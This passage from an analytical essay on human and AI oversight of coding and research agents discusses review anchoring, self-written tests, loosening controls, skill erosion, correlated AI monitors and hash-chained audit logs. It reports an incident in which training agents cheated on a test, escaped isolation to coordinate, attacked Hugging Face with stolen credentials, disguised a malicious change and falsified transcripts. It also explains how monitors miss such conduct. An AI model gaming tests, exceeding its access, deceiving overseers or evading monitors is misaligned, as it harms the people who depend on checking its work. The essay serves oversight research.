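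These delays therefore support the third premise less than they seem to. If an operator can say in advance what must never happen, software can search for it, and people need to read only what the search finds. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI has monitored all its frontier training runs and evaluations this way since the summer. When a model in training reached the live internet in September, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, the new system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had broken in. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert because OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like. Both cases involve agents that escaped onto the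 internet, and neither shows whether the system would flag an agent that falsely claims to have checked last year's orders.

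## When the systems also write the standard they are judged by

If the shop hired enough reviewers to spend an hour on every change, a reviewer could read each altered line of the Norwegian fix, run the tests and study the documentation. But she needs something to compare the change with, and if agents wrote the tests, the documentation and much of the surrounding program, she is mostly comparing one agent's work with another's. The extra time helps her much more if she also has a standard the agents did not supply, such as the carrier's record of when parcels arrived or her own understanding of how the program should behave.

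In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examine how an AI developer could get into this position. They modelled a generic company whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own code. They drew the details from public material: the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, system cards and risk reports, OpenAI's description of how it monitors its coding agents, and Californian and European law. The company is fairly careful. People usually review the agent's code before merging it, unusual commands need approval, and AI monitors read the agent's sessions afterwards and refer a few to people. Carlucci and colleagues asked whether people could still lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

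The analysis used three methods from safety engineering, designed for accidents that can happen when no single part has failed. System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks the published description of an organisation's controls for gaps, such as a power that nobody holds. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who controls what and identifies how each control could do harm by being absent, mistaken or badly timed. For example, a safety team might shut down an agent only after it has produced something dangerous, because the company's decision procedure took too long. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to find what can go wrong when every control works as designed and ordinary variation adds up. FRAM produced four patterns, each a way the reviewer's standard can weaken.

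### The explanation arrives with the code

An agent writes a code change and an explanation of it. The engineer who set the task submits both as one pull request, and the reviewer reads the explanation before the code or alongside it. By the time she judges the code, she already expects it to do a particular thing, so she checks whether it does. Carlucci and colleagues call this "rationale-anchored review". They stress that time pressure isn't the cause, because the explanation influences careful readers too.

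In the shop, the reviewer reads "Corrects the time zone for Norwegian orders" and spends her hour testing Norwegian orders with several dates and times of day. These tests are sensible, but they don't lead her to check Swedish orders. If she had seen only the altered lines, she would have had to start by asking what the function was for and which parts of the program used it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites findings that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. One remedy it lists is for reviewers to record their own view first. The shop's reviewer could read the original task and write down which parts of the program a fix ought to affect before opening the description. That takes a few minutes, but she can only do it if she knows the program well.

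### Tests and documents that carry the agent's judgement

Carlucci and colleagues describe a loop they call "codebase saturation." The agent writes code and an explanation, the engineer submits them, a reviewer accepts them into the codebase, and the agent reads the codebase as background for its next task. Each round adds to the material that people and monitors use to tell normal code from abnormal code. If the agent has a consistent bias, that bias gradually gets into the tests meant to catch it.

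Suppose the shop's warehouse ships orders until 8 p.m., but an agent wrongly assumes the cutoff is 6 p.m. It uses 6 p.m. in the delivery calculation, the test for that calculation, and the documentation. A month later, another agent reads the documentation and applies the same cutoff to a new order-tracking page. Then an engineer who has visited the warehouse corrects the calculation, and the test fails. Anyone who judges changes by the tests will conclude that the correction is wrong.

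The speed of this depends on how fast the program grows. Say that people wrote all of it to begin with, that it doubles in size every year without anyone deleting anything, and that agents write 80% of the new lines. For every 100 original lines, the agents' share is then:

after one year: 80 ÷ 200 = 40%

after two years: (80 + 160) ÷ 400 = 60%

A large share of agent-written tests isn't bad in itself. Programmers also write tests that repeat their own misunderstandings, though these vary more than one model's. Outside evidence can reveal an error that the code and its tests share. Customers will probably tell the shop if their parcels keep arriving a day early, but the shop may never learn of an error in an internal calculation that no customer sees.

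### Controls that loosen together

Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower weakening of oversight that comes from a company's policies. The same policies set what the agent may do, what reviewers must check and when the monitor raises an alert. Over months, people grant exceptions to the permissions, delete alert rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements alone while the number of changes grows. They have sensible reasons for each decision, but the decisions respond to the same pressures, such as tiredness with false alarms and growing trust in the agent, so they tend to weaken all three controls together.

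A small calculation shows why the direction matters. Suppose a harmful change has to get past the permissions, the reviewer and the monitor, each of which misses 10% of such changes independently of the others. If each then loosens until it misses 30%, the share that gets past all of them rises 27-fold:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

No single control has become more than three times worse, so someone who checks them one at a time might not be alarmed. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes the controls miss different things. If they all came to miss the same changes, 30% would get through.

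Someone should be responsible for noticing when a system writes the standard it is judged by. Using STECA, Carlucci and colleagues searched the public documents for who owns each control and found several owners missing. The documents name nobody responsible for maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, or reporting incidents. They describe four mechanisms that enforce rules, including the list of commands an agent may run without approval, but not who writes the rules. They name someone who can temporarily allow a model to be used before a full audit, but nobody responsible for pausing or restricting one. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have people in all these jobs without publishing the fact. Outsiders can't tell, even though the law already requires the risk assessments and summaries.

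In the remaining pattern, a company switches to a new model and the agent's habits change at once, while the monitors are still tuned to the old model. The mismatch is greatest if staff get the new model before testing is complete. For example, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is less revealing than its predecessor's. A monitor that relied on incriminating remarks in that text would therefore raise fewer alerts after the switch, and an overseer could easily mistake this for better behaviour.

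Nobody has yet observed these patterns in operation. Carlucci and colleagues derived them from documents that describe how the work is supposed to go, whereas FRAM is meant for studying how people actually do it. They say other analysts would plausibly identify different hazards. They used a language model to help suggest candidate patterns and discarded two that didn't hold up. They don't rank the rest by likelihood because the data needed to do so isn't public. They also assume the agent isn't deliberately evading its controls.

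The patterns are therefore plausible hypotheses. The loosening of controls partly matches what happened at the software company that doubled its output, where people came to review a smaller share of changes, but that is only one control at one company. Testing the hypothesis would require figures over time for several controls at once, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, and at present only the developers have them.

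### Knowledge that isn't in the documents

If the tests and documents can't serve as an independent standard, the reviewer has to rely more on what she knows herself. The computer scientist Peter Naur gave the classic account of this knowledge in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the code and documents express only part of it. A programmer who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with and why each part of the program is the way it is, and can see how to fit in a new requirement.

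Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second team took over the compiler to extend it. They had the full documentation and could ask the original team for advice, but repeatedly proposed additions that ignored what the compiler's structure already made possible. The original team saw the problem immediately and could suggest simple solutions within that structure. Naur concluded that a program effectively dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that documents alone can't revive it.

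This argument rests on a few cases and may be too strong now. An agent can read an entire codebase in minutes and produce a usable account of it, which no new programmer in 1985 could do. But that account is another self-report, and the overseer needs some of the theory to tell whether it is right. In the shop, the engineer who wrote two sentences about Norwegian delivery dates never built a theory of the delivery code, and a new run of the agent has only what the previous run wrote down.

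Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem two years before Naur, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators' skills and awareness of the situation decline, so they are least prepared to intervene when it matters most. Bainbridge's operators lose knowledge they once had. Recent experiments mostly test for the problem that concerned Naur, in which people never had the knowledge.

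### What the experiments measured

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, report a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 developers learned Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding faults, reading code and understanding concepts.

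The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The largest gap was in finding faults, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had little commercial reason to want this result.

How the developers used the assistant seems to have made a large difference. Those who handed over the whole task took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Those who had the assistant write the code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Developers who kept asking the assistant to fix their errors did worst, taking 31 minutes and scoring 24%. These groups are tiny, because Shen and Tamkin sorted only about 26 AI users into six patterns. The developers also chose their own approach, so the better learners may just have been more curious.

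Students who use AI can also produce better work while remembering less of it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, and 26 without it scored 69%. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. At a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Recalling a line is a crude measure of the ability to review code, because a good reviewer doesn't need to know the code by heart.

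*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of 59 computer science students, comes closer to Naur's example because participants had to extend the program they had made. Those who used an agent were productive at first but understood the code less well, which made it harder to extend. On the first task they gave about half as many instructions as chatbot users did (5.8 against 11.6), so they had fewer occasions to think about the program.

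Not every study finds harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had used an early code generator did no worse later without it. However, they were learning to write their first programs and did not have to supervise anything.

None of these experiments shows that experts lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence that they do comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Critics pointed out that the study was observational and that the doctors were doing many more colonoscopies in the later period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could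 explain some of the fall. The study is a reason for concern about expert reviewers, but fairly weak evidence about them, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a different skill from judging a program.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further than these results, arguing that current ways of building and using agents damage human oversight. They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an overseer who mostly approves an agent's steps stops practising the work, loses track of the situation, gets tired of approving, and begins to rely on signs such as fluent prose or passing tests.

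Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make the records worse. A tired overseer approves quickly, and the developer treats her approval as a sign of success when training the next version of the system. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make it even harder for her to judge the work. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval as a stand-in for correct work. They call the loop "potential" and don't report a case in which anyone has traced it from start to finish.

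They consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine only has to evaluate the results, whereas an agent's overseer has to authorise actions while keeping track of a long plan. They also say agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time.

A better reply is that the harm depends on how people use AI. The developers in the Anthropic trial who used it to understand their code learned a great deal. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, found that stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill, but not among users who had reached elite student competitions. Among newer competitors who reached one of those contests, a larger shift towards AI-style practice went with better results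 when AI was banned. The data can't establish that AI helped them, since competitions that ban AI may admit people who have kept practising, but the results fit badly with the idea that using AI erodes everyone's skills.

This reply weakens the slogan more than the practical advice. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend that overseers regularly do the work without AI, rotate between tasks and be tested with planted errors. The disagreement is mostly about what happens by default. An operator that gives its reviewers two and a half minutes per change isn't encouraging them to use AI in the way that preserved learning, which takes longer. On current evidence, overseers can keep their skill, but probably only if someone pays for the extra time this takes.

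In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) instead argues that people should commit in advance to deferring to AI advice, because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so follow the advice least when it would help them most. That may be right where researchers have measured the advice and found it better than people's judgement. It doesn't apply as well to agents that report on their own work, because an operator that defers to an agent's report loses the means of checking whether it should have.

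### Two papers that the experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the reviewers did have their own standard. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for use of the model and additional computing power to write its own paper. The agents handled all the engineering. Researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in one verdict and certain of the other.

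The agent that scored 1 was working with a model that makes predictions from tables of data. It had to design an alarm for when changes in the data make the model less accurate. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would. It then recommended a simpler test based on the model's outputs. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried fail, so he could accept the experiments, but he rejected the conclusion as "a huge leap". He also recognised that other researchers had already published the recommended test, in whole or in part. He knew that the code for a competing method was public, so he asked why the agent had written its own version to compare against.

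An ordinary reviewer could have spotted the leap in logic, but would have had more trouble with the rest. She might have wasted effort doubting sound experiments, or credited the agent with inventing the test.

The other paper was about whether adjusting a language model's internal weights can control its personality traits. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute saw that the agent had picked its five traits by hand, and that it measured each trait partly by counting words typical of the text it had trained the model on. A general reviewer might have noticed both. He also knew that the kinds of misbehaviour the agent had failed to produce are difficult to produce, so he attributed the failure largely to its small training sets. Because he had worked on the same question, he knew what such a map of traits could be used for, and that the agent had missed this use in its paper.

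Independent knowledge helped expose these flaws, but AI reviewers that the agents consulted also raised many of the same criticisms. The reviewers listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Much of the human experts' contribution was knowing which flaws mattered.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Developers have since released stronger models, although a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. The agents' papers were also candid. Nguyen praised their thorough account of limitations, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in them. In five instances, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, but the agent in charge caught each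 one before the final draft. The experts therefore showed that they could recognise poor judgement in an honest record, but the study did not test whether they could find a false result that the agents had concealed.

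## Using AI systems to read what AI systems wrote

The AI reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment were reading honest papers. Work done in August 2026 was a harder test of the fourth premise, that AI readers do not make up for what people can't check. Three researchers used AI agents to read the records of about 1,200 other agents, some of which had tried to falsify those records.

### The investigation at OpenAI

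In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, which the test's developers had included unintentionally, the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. Agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating.

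*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

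OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They also disclose that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions.

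That pressure would most likely soften what they wrote about OpenAI. It gives less reason to doubt their criticism of the AI readers, because that criticism reflects badly on both OpenAI's model and their own method.

They had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even at an average of one million tokens, the transcripts would contain about a billion words:

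1,000,000,000 words ÷ 250 words per minute ≈ 67,000 hours

Reading that much text would take one person about 33 years of full-time work. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, AI agents could go through the same text once in a little over three minutes.

### What the AI readers got wrong

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading for the investigators. They read every transcript in sections short enough for the model to process at once, listed passages that showed a particular behaviour, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. The investigators ran twelve of these sweeps over the full set, looking for behaviours such as attempts to deceive or warn people. After a sweep, another agent usually read the top-rated passages and a random sample of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and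 wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read these write-ups and checked selected passages themselves.

The AI agents read far more records than people could and wrote an analysis that was much shorter but still too long, at well over a thousand pages. At two minutes a page, reading it would take more than 33 hours, and many passages made no sense without their context. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis.

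Some of the analysis was wrong. An agent that prepared an early figure left out a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had thought of alerting people returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine.

The AI readers also missed some falsified passages. The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, all in small tests that were easy to spot. An early sweep for deception missed these passages, and a later sweep designed to find them overlooked several. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they can't rule it out.

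An agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had described the change in the pull request as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the agent that submitted the change had got approval from the message board. That approval came from other agents on the same unauthorised board.

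Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Like a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before looking at the code, an AI reader may have read many pages of the agent's reasons for a harmful act before reaching the act itself. The investigators therefore worry that their report is too charitable about the agents' reasoning and may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

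Another problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on it, and nearly all the rest ran on an internal research model. The investigators didn't see any analysis agent lie to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

### Findings that someone could check

Other parts of the AI readers' work were much better, and the investigators could check it against other evidence. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They took a random sample of messages from the board and had an agent look for the transcript in which each was written. It found the transcripts for only three of fifteen messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, concluded that its original selection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and then supplied a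 much fuller set.

AI readers had earlier helped to show that most of the record was missing. In the fuller set, an agent traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them, and probably identified the author of six more. This helped to show that most of the record was now there. A person can quickly check a trace by opening the transcript at that action and looking for the message.

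The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Analysis agents helped write a program that estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test it, the investigators hid known times one by one, about 139,000 in all, and compared each with the program's estimate. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, in a stretch with few known times. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the program's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

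These checks worked because the raw log contained the answer to each question. The log had no such answer for how serious an act was or which findings deserved attention, so when an agent judged those things, the investigators had to rely on their own reading of a small selection. The fourth premise is therefore too strong for questions like which agent wrote a message, but much closer to the truth for questions about how bad an act was and what else to look at.

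Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but they also say that a similar investigation in the time they had would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. Both statements are plausible, since enough time would have meant decades of reading. The realistic alternative to a flawed AI analysis was a few people reading a tiny sample.

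### Whether the help keeps up with the difficulty

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the difficulty of understanding incidents and overseeing agents appears to be growing faster than the help that more capable AI provides. The AI readers were about as capable as the agents whose transcripts they read, but those agents were still not easy to understand. A single reader could take in only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, and the readers sometimes had trouble getting informative analysis from their subagents.

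The investigators' understanding changed greatly on the third visit, when they first learned that agents had falsified transcripts and that one agent had assigned much of the research into cheating. They had earlier mistaken part of that agent's name for the name of a project phase. They also received the fuller set of transcripts on that visit, so missing data explains some of the delay.

Greenblatt lists four circumstances that made this investigation easier than later ones may be. The agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language. There were fewer of them than future incidents may involve, and they weren't generally much more capable than people. The investigators also had no strong reason to think the AI readers would sabotage the work. He thinks these advantages probably won't last.

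His conclusion is the informed judgement of someone who had just done the work, but it compares two rates of growth, and one incident can't establish either. Investigators now know a good part of the story, so a fairer test would be to give the same transcripts to later models and measure how quickly each one finds the falsified passages or identifies the coordinating agent. His conclusion would gain support if later models did much better on this old incident while investigators still struggled just as much with new ones.

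Explaining an incident is also harder than noticing one. When one agent discovered the board, it wrote in its reasoning text, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". An AI monitor could flag that passage without understanding 1,200 agents. OpenAI's newer monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes when a model reached the live internet in September. Overseers may therefore be able to stop some incidents they can't explain, which would still be substantive oversight. But an operator that can't explain an incident will find it harder to prevent the next one, and a less openly excited agent would be harder to catch.

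### A third of the bugs that got through

Code review is a more ordinary task that consists mostly of noticing problems. Anthropic tested its automated Claude reviewer on past changes to its own code and found that running it on every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, before they reached users.

All these bugs had already got past whatever checks Anthropic had at the time, so the figure is an estimate of what an AI reader adds to them. In the earlier example with 20 bad actions, the human reviewer caught 5.4 and missed 14.6. If an AI reader with access to the code caught a third of those she missed, the total would nearly double:

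5.4 + (14.6 ÷ 3) ≈ 10.3

This is the best evidence for AI readers, and it suggests that they miss at least partly different problems than people do. But Anthropic, which sells Claude, reported the result itself and didn't say how often the reviewer objects to good changes, so the figure alone doesn't establish how well the reviewer tells bad changes from good ones.

The sample also includes only bugs that caused an incident, so it leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. And Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code, so the result is weak evidence about whether Claude would notice the kinds of mistake that Claude itself tends to make. Overseers need to know this now that Claude writes most of the code.

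### Tests that the tested model helped to repair

An operator deciding how far to trust an AI reader will probably look at its test results, which the model may also have helped produce. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluation process increasingly relies on its own models. Staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic says that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer didn't intend, could influence the tests that measure it. It also warns that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

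An honest mistake could have the same effect. Suppose a test of hacking ability has 100 tasks, and the software crashes on ten of them. The model repairs the software so that a crash counts as a failed task. If the model had solved all ten, a true score of 30% is recorded as 20%, and the model looks safer than it is. The repaired software runs without errors, so nobody has an obvious reason to look at it again.

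Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. It thought that its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. Neither reason covers honest mistakes, and the second is partly circular, because the model had helped to debug or analyse some of the evaluations Anthropic relied on. Anthropic also drew on outside testers and on observations of the model in everyday use.

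*Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, objects that most of the card is Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. That is the commentator's impression, and Anthropic gives no figure for it. But the company relied mainly on people for one of the most important questions, whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could have ruled this out, so the company turned to qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with the tools available then or soon afterwards, although some thought it might with sufficiently powerful tools.

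Sixteen colleagues can give only a rough measurement, and they may share their employer's assumptions. But they had their own experience of working with the model, which a bug in the evaluation software could not change.

### Two readers with the same blind spot

Adding a second reader is an obvious response to an unreliable one, but how much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same things.

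Say that each reader misses 30% of bad actions. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them. If the misses are related, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the share that each reader misses and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one reader's misses say nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that both always miss the same actions. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is

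0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%

| Correlation | Bad actions that both miss | Out of 20 | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.8 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 3.9 | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 6 | 100% |

One reader alone would miss 6 of the 20 bad actions. A second reader would catch 4.2 of those on average if its misses were uncorrelated with the first reader's, but only 2.1 if the correlation were 0.5. In general, a correlation of ρ reduces the second reader's benefit by a fraction ρ.

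Adding more readers may not solve the problem. In a simple model that fits the formula, the readers all reach the same verdict on half of the actions and judge the other half independently. With three readers, about 16.4% of the bad actions get past all of them, and adding more readers never brings that figure below 15%. An overseer who received ten clean reports might feel very safe, even though the last seven would have added almost no assurance.

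The two analysis agents that played down the malicious pull request are an example of a shared error. One example can't show how strongly such errors are correlated, especially since the second agent was reviewing the first one's account, not making a fresh judgement.

Several things could lower the correlation. Models from different developers may have different habits, although they have probably learned from much of the same public text. Readers can also work from different evidence. If the shop's first AI reviewer sees the agent's description and the second sees only the altered lines, a misleading description can mislead only the first. An ordinary program may differ even more. Another copy of the agent that fixed the Norwegian dates might overlook the Swedish orders too, but a program that lists every use of a function would probably catch the problem.

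An operator can measure the correlation for its own readers by planting known faults. Suppose it plants 200, each reader misses 60, and 39 of the missed faults are the same. Then p is 0.3, the share that both miss is 0.195, and the correlation is

(0.195 − 0.09) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.5

The planted faults need to resemble the ones agents make. If people invent them, the test may overstate how well AI readers catch real faults, because an AI reader similar to the author could tend to overlook the faults the author makes unknowingly.

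Comparing open-ended analyses is harder than counting planted faults, because two readers can describe the same problem in different words. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, encountered this problem with a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, the hazard analysis that Carlucci and colleagues also used. The tool originally compared two models' analyses by the names they gave to each item, so it reported 100% disagreement when the models used different names for the same component. Matching items by shared words worked better, but for most kinds of item it still found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than a comparison based on meaning. An operator who used the original method could have concluded that two very similar readers were independent.

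Choosing better readers may matter as much as choosing different ones. By the formula, two readers that each miss 30%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5, do about as well as one reader that misses 20%. Tetteh and colleagues also tested how many of the tool's 29 safety principles pairs of models could work out from its design. A pair of Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4, recovered 26, while a weaker pair recovered 15. The scoring matched key phrases and did not measure whether the two models in a pair missed the same principles. Still, the result suggests that adding a second reader does not make up for a weak first one, even though both models in the stronger pair came from the same developer.

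## What an audit trail can and cannot prove

An operator can add more readers, but they can find only what the records contain. The first premise matters only if overseers depend on what the systems write about themselves, which the operator can partly control. In the shop, the build server logged the test results, so nobody has to take the agent's word that the tests passed, but no server logged whether the change affected other countries.

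An audit trail is a set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. A good audit trail makes many of an agent's statements about its actions unnecessary, but it helps much less with statements about whether those actions were right.

### Records of the whole process

A process is reviewable if a competent outsider can check it with the time and evidence available. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) develops reviewability as a framework for automated decisions about people, such as whether someone gets credit or housing. It borrows the approach from English administrative law, in which a court reviewing an official's decision generally asks whether the official reached it properly, not whether it was right. For example, the official must not rely on irrelevant information or delegate the decision entirely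 to someone else. A court can often check such things without an account of the official's reasoning, and officials have no general duty under English law to give one.

Cobbe and colleagues think that research on accountability has concentrated too much on explaining models, when many problems start elsewhere, such as in an organisation's purpose for using a model. They want records from four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and later investigation. At the shop, these records would show who decided that an agent could change the delivery code, what access it got, why one approval was enough, and what the company did after the orders failed. Even a perfect explanation of the agent's reasoning would contain none of this. Companies may fail to keep such records because nobody realised they would matter, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity".

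Cobbe and colleagues say that the information in an audit trail should be relevant to the people the operator answers to, accurate (which includes complete and representative), proportionate, and comprehensible to those who will use it. Keeping every record can make the important one hard to find, whether or not the operator intended that. A partial record can also mislead, because it may show a problem in one place when the cause was in another.

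The framework is a method for deciding what to record, and the paper doesn't test whether reviewers who have these records catch more mistakes. The framework also predates today's agents, which can make thousands of small choices in one run, so proportionality is probably the hardest of the four tests to apply to them.

### Six things a trail has to settle

An outsider who wants to reconstruct what an agent did needs answers to six questions.

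| Property | Question | How it could fail in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the trail include every action? | The agent changes the database by a route that nobody logs |
| Order | What happened first? | Two servers' clocks disagree, so the approval seems to follow the merge |
| Identity | Which agent or person did it? | The agent works through an engineer's account |
| Authority | Who allowed it? | The log shows a refund but no rule or approval behind it |
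| Integrity | Has anyone changed the entries since? | Someone alters an amount after a customer complains |
| Retention | Does the entry still exist? | The server deletes logs after 30 days, and the fault appears after five weeks |

Readers of an audit trail can easily confuse who acted with whether they were authorised to act. In the attack on Hugging Face, an agent used stolen credentials, so a log of accounts would have identified the credentials' owner instead of the agent. Even a log that correctly identifies the agent doesn't establish that anyone had authorised it to act.

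### Three entries and a number kept elsewhere

Cryptography can do a lot to help prove an audit trail's integrity and order. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that give the same number.

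*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes how to use hash functions to make it infeasible to back-date or forward-date a document, even with the time-stamping service's help. One method links the documents in a chain, so that each new record depends on the one before. Logging software can link records of an agent's actions in the same way.

Ordinary arithmetic is enough for a toy version. Suppose the shop's agent pays a supplier 250, refunds a customer 400 and pays a courier 120. To get each entry's hash, the software multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. It starts from 0:

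entry 1: 7 × 0 + 250 = 250, remainder 56

entry 2: 7 × 56 + 400 = 792, remainder 16

entry 3: 7 × 16 + 120 = 232, remainder 38

That evening the software sends the last hash, 38, to the shop's outside accountant. A week later, someone with access to the log changes the refund from 400 to 40. She has three options:

1. She changes only the amount. Anyone who repeats the calculation for entry 2 now gets 44, but the log says 16.
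2. She also changes that hash to 44. Entry 3 should then have the hash 40, but the log says 38.
3. She changes that one too. The log is now consistent, but it ends in 40 and the accountant has 38.

The accountant's copy matters because anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every hash in it. The chain proves very little against an operator who keeps the only copy. If the shop sends its hash once a day, someone can still rewrite that day's entries before the hash goes out.

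The toy function is far too weak for real use. Changing the refund to 303 leaves the hash of entry 2 at 16, so the hash would not reveal the change. SHA-256, a widely used function, has about 10^77 possible values, and no one has found two texts with the same hash.

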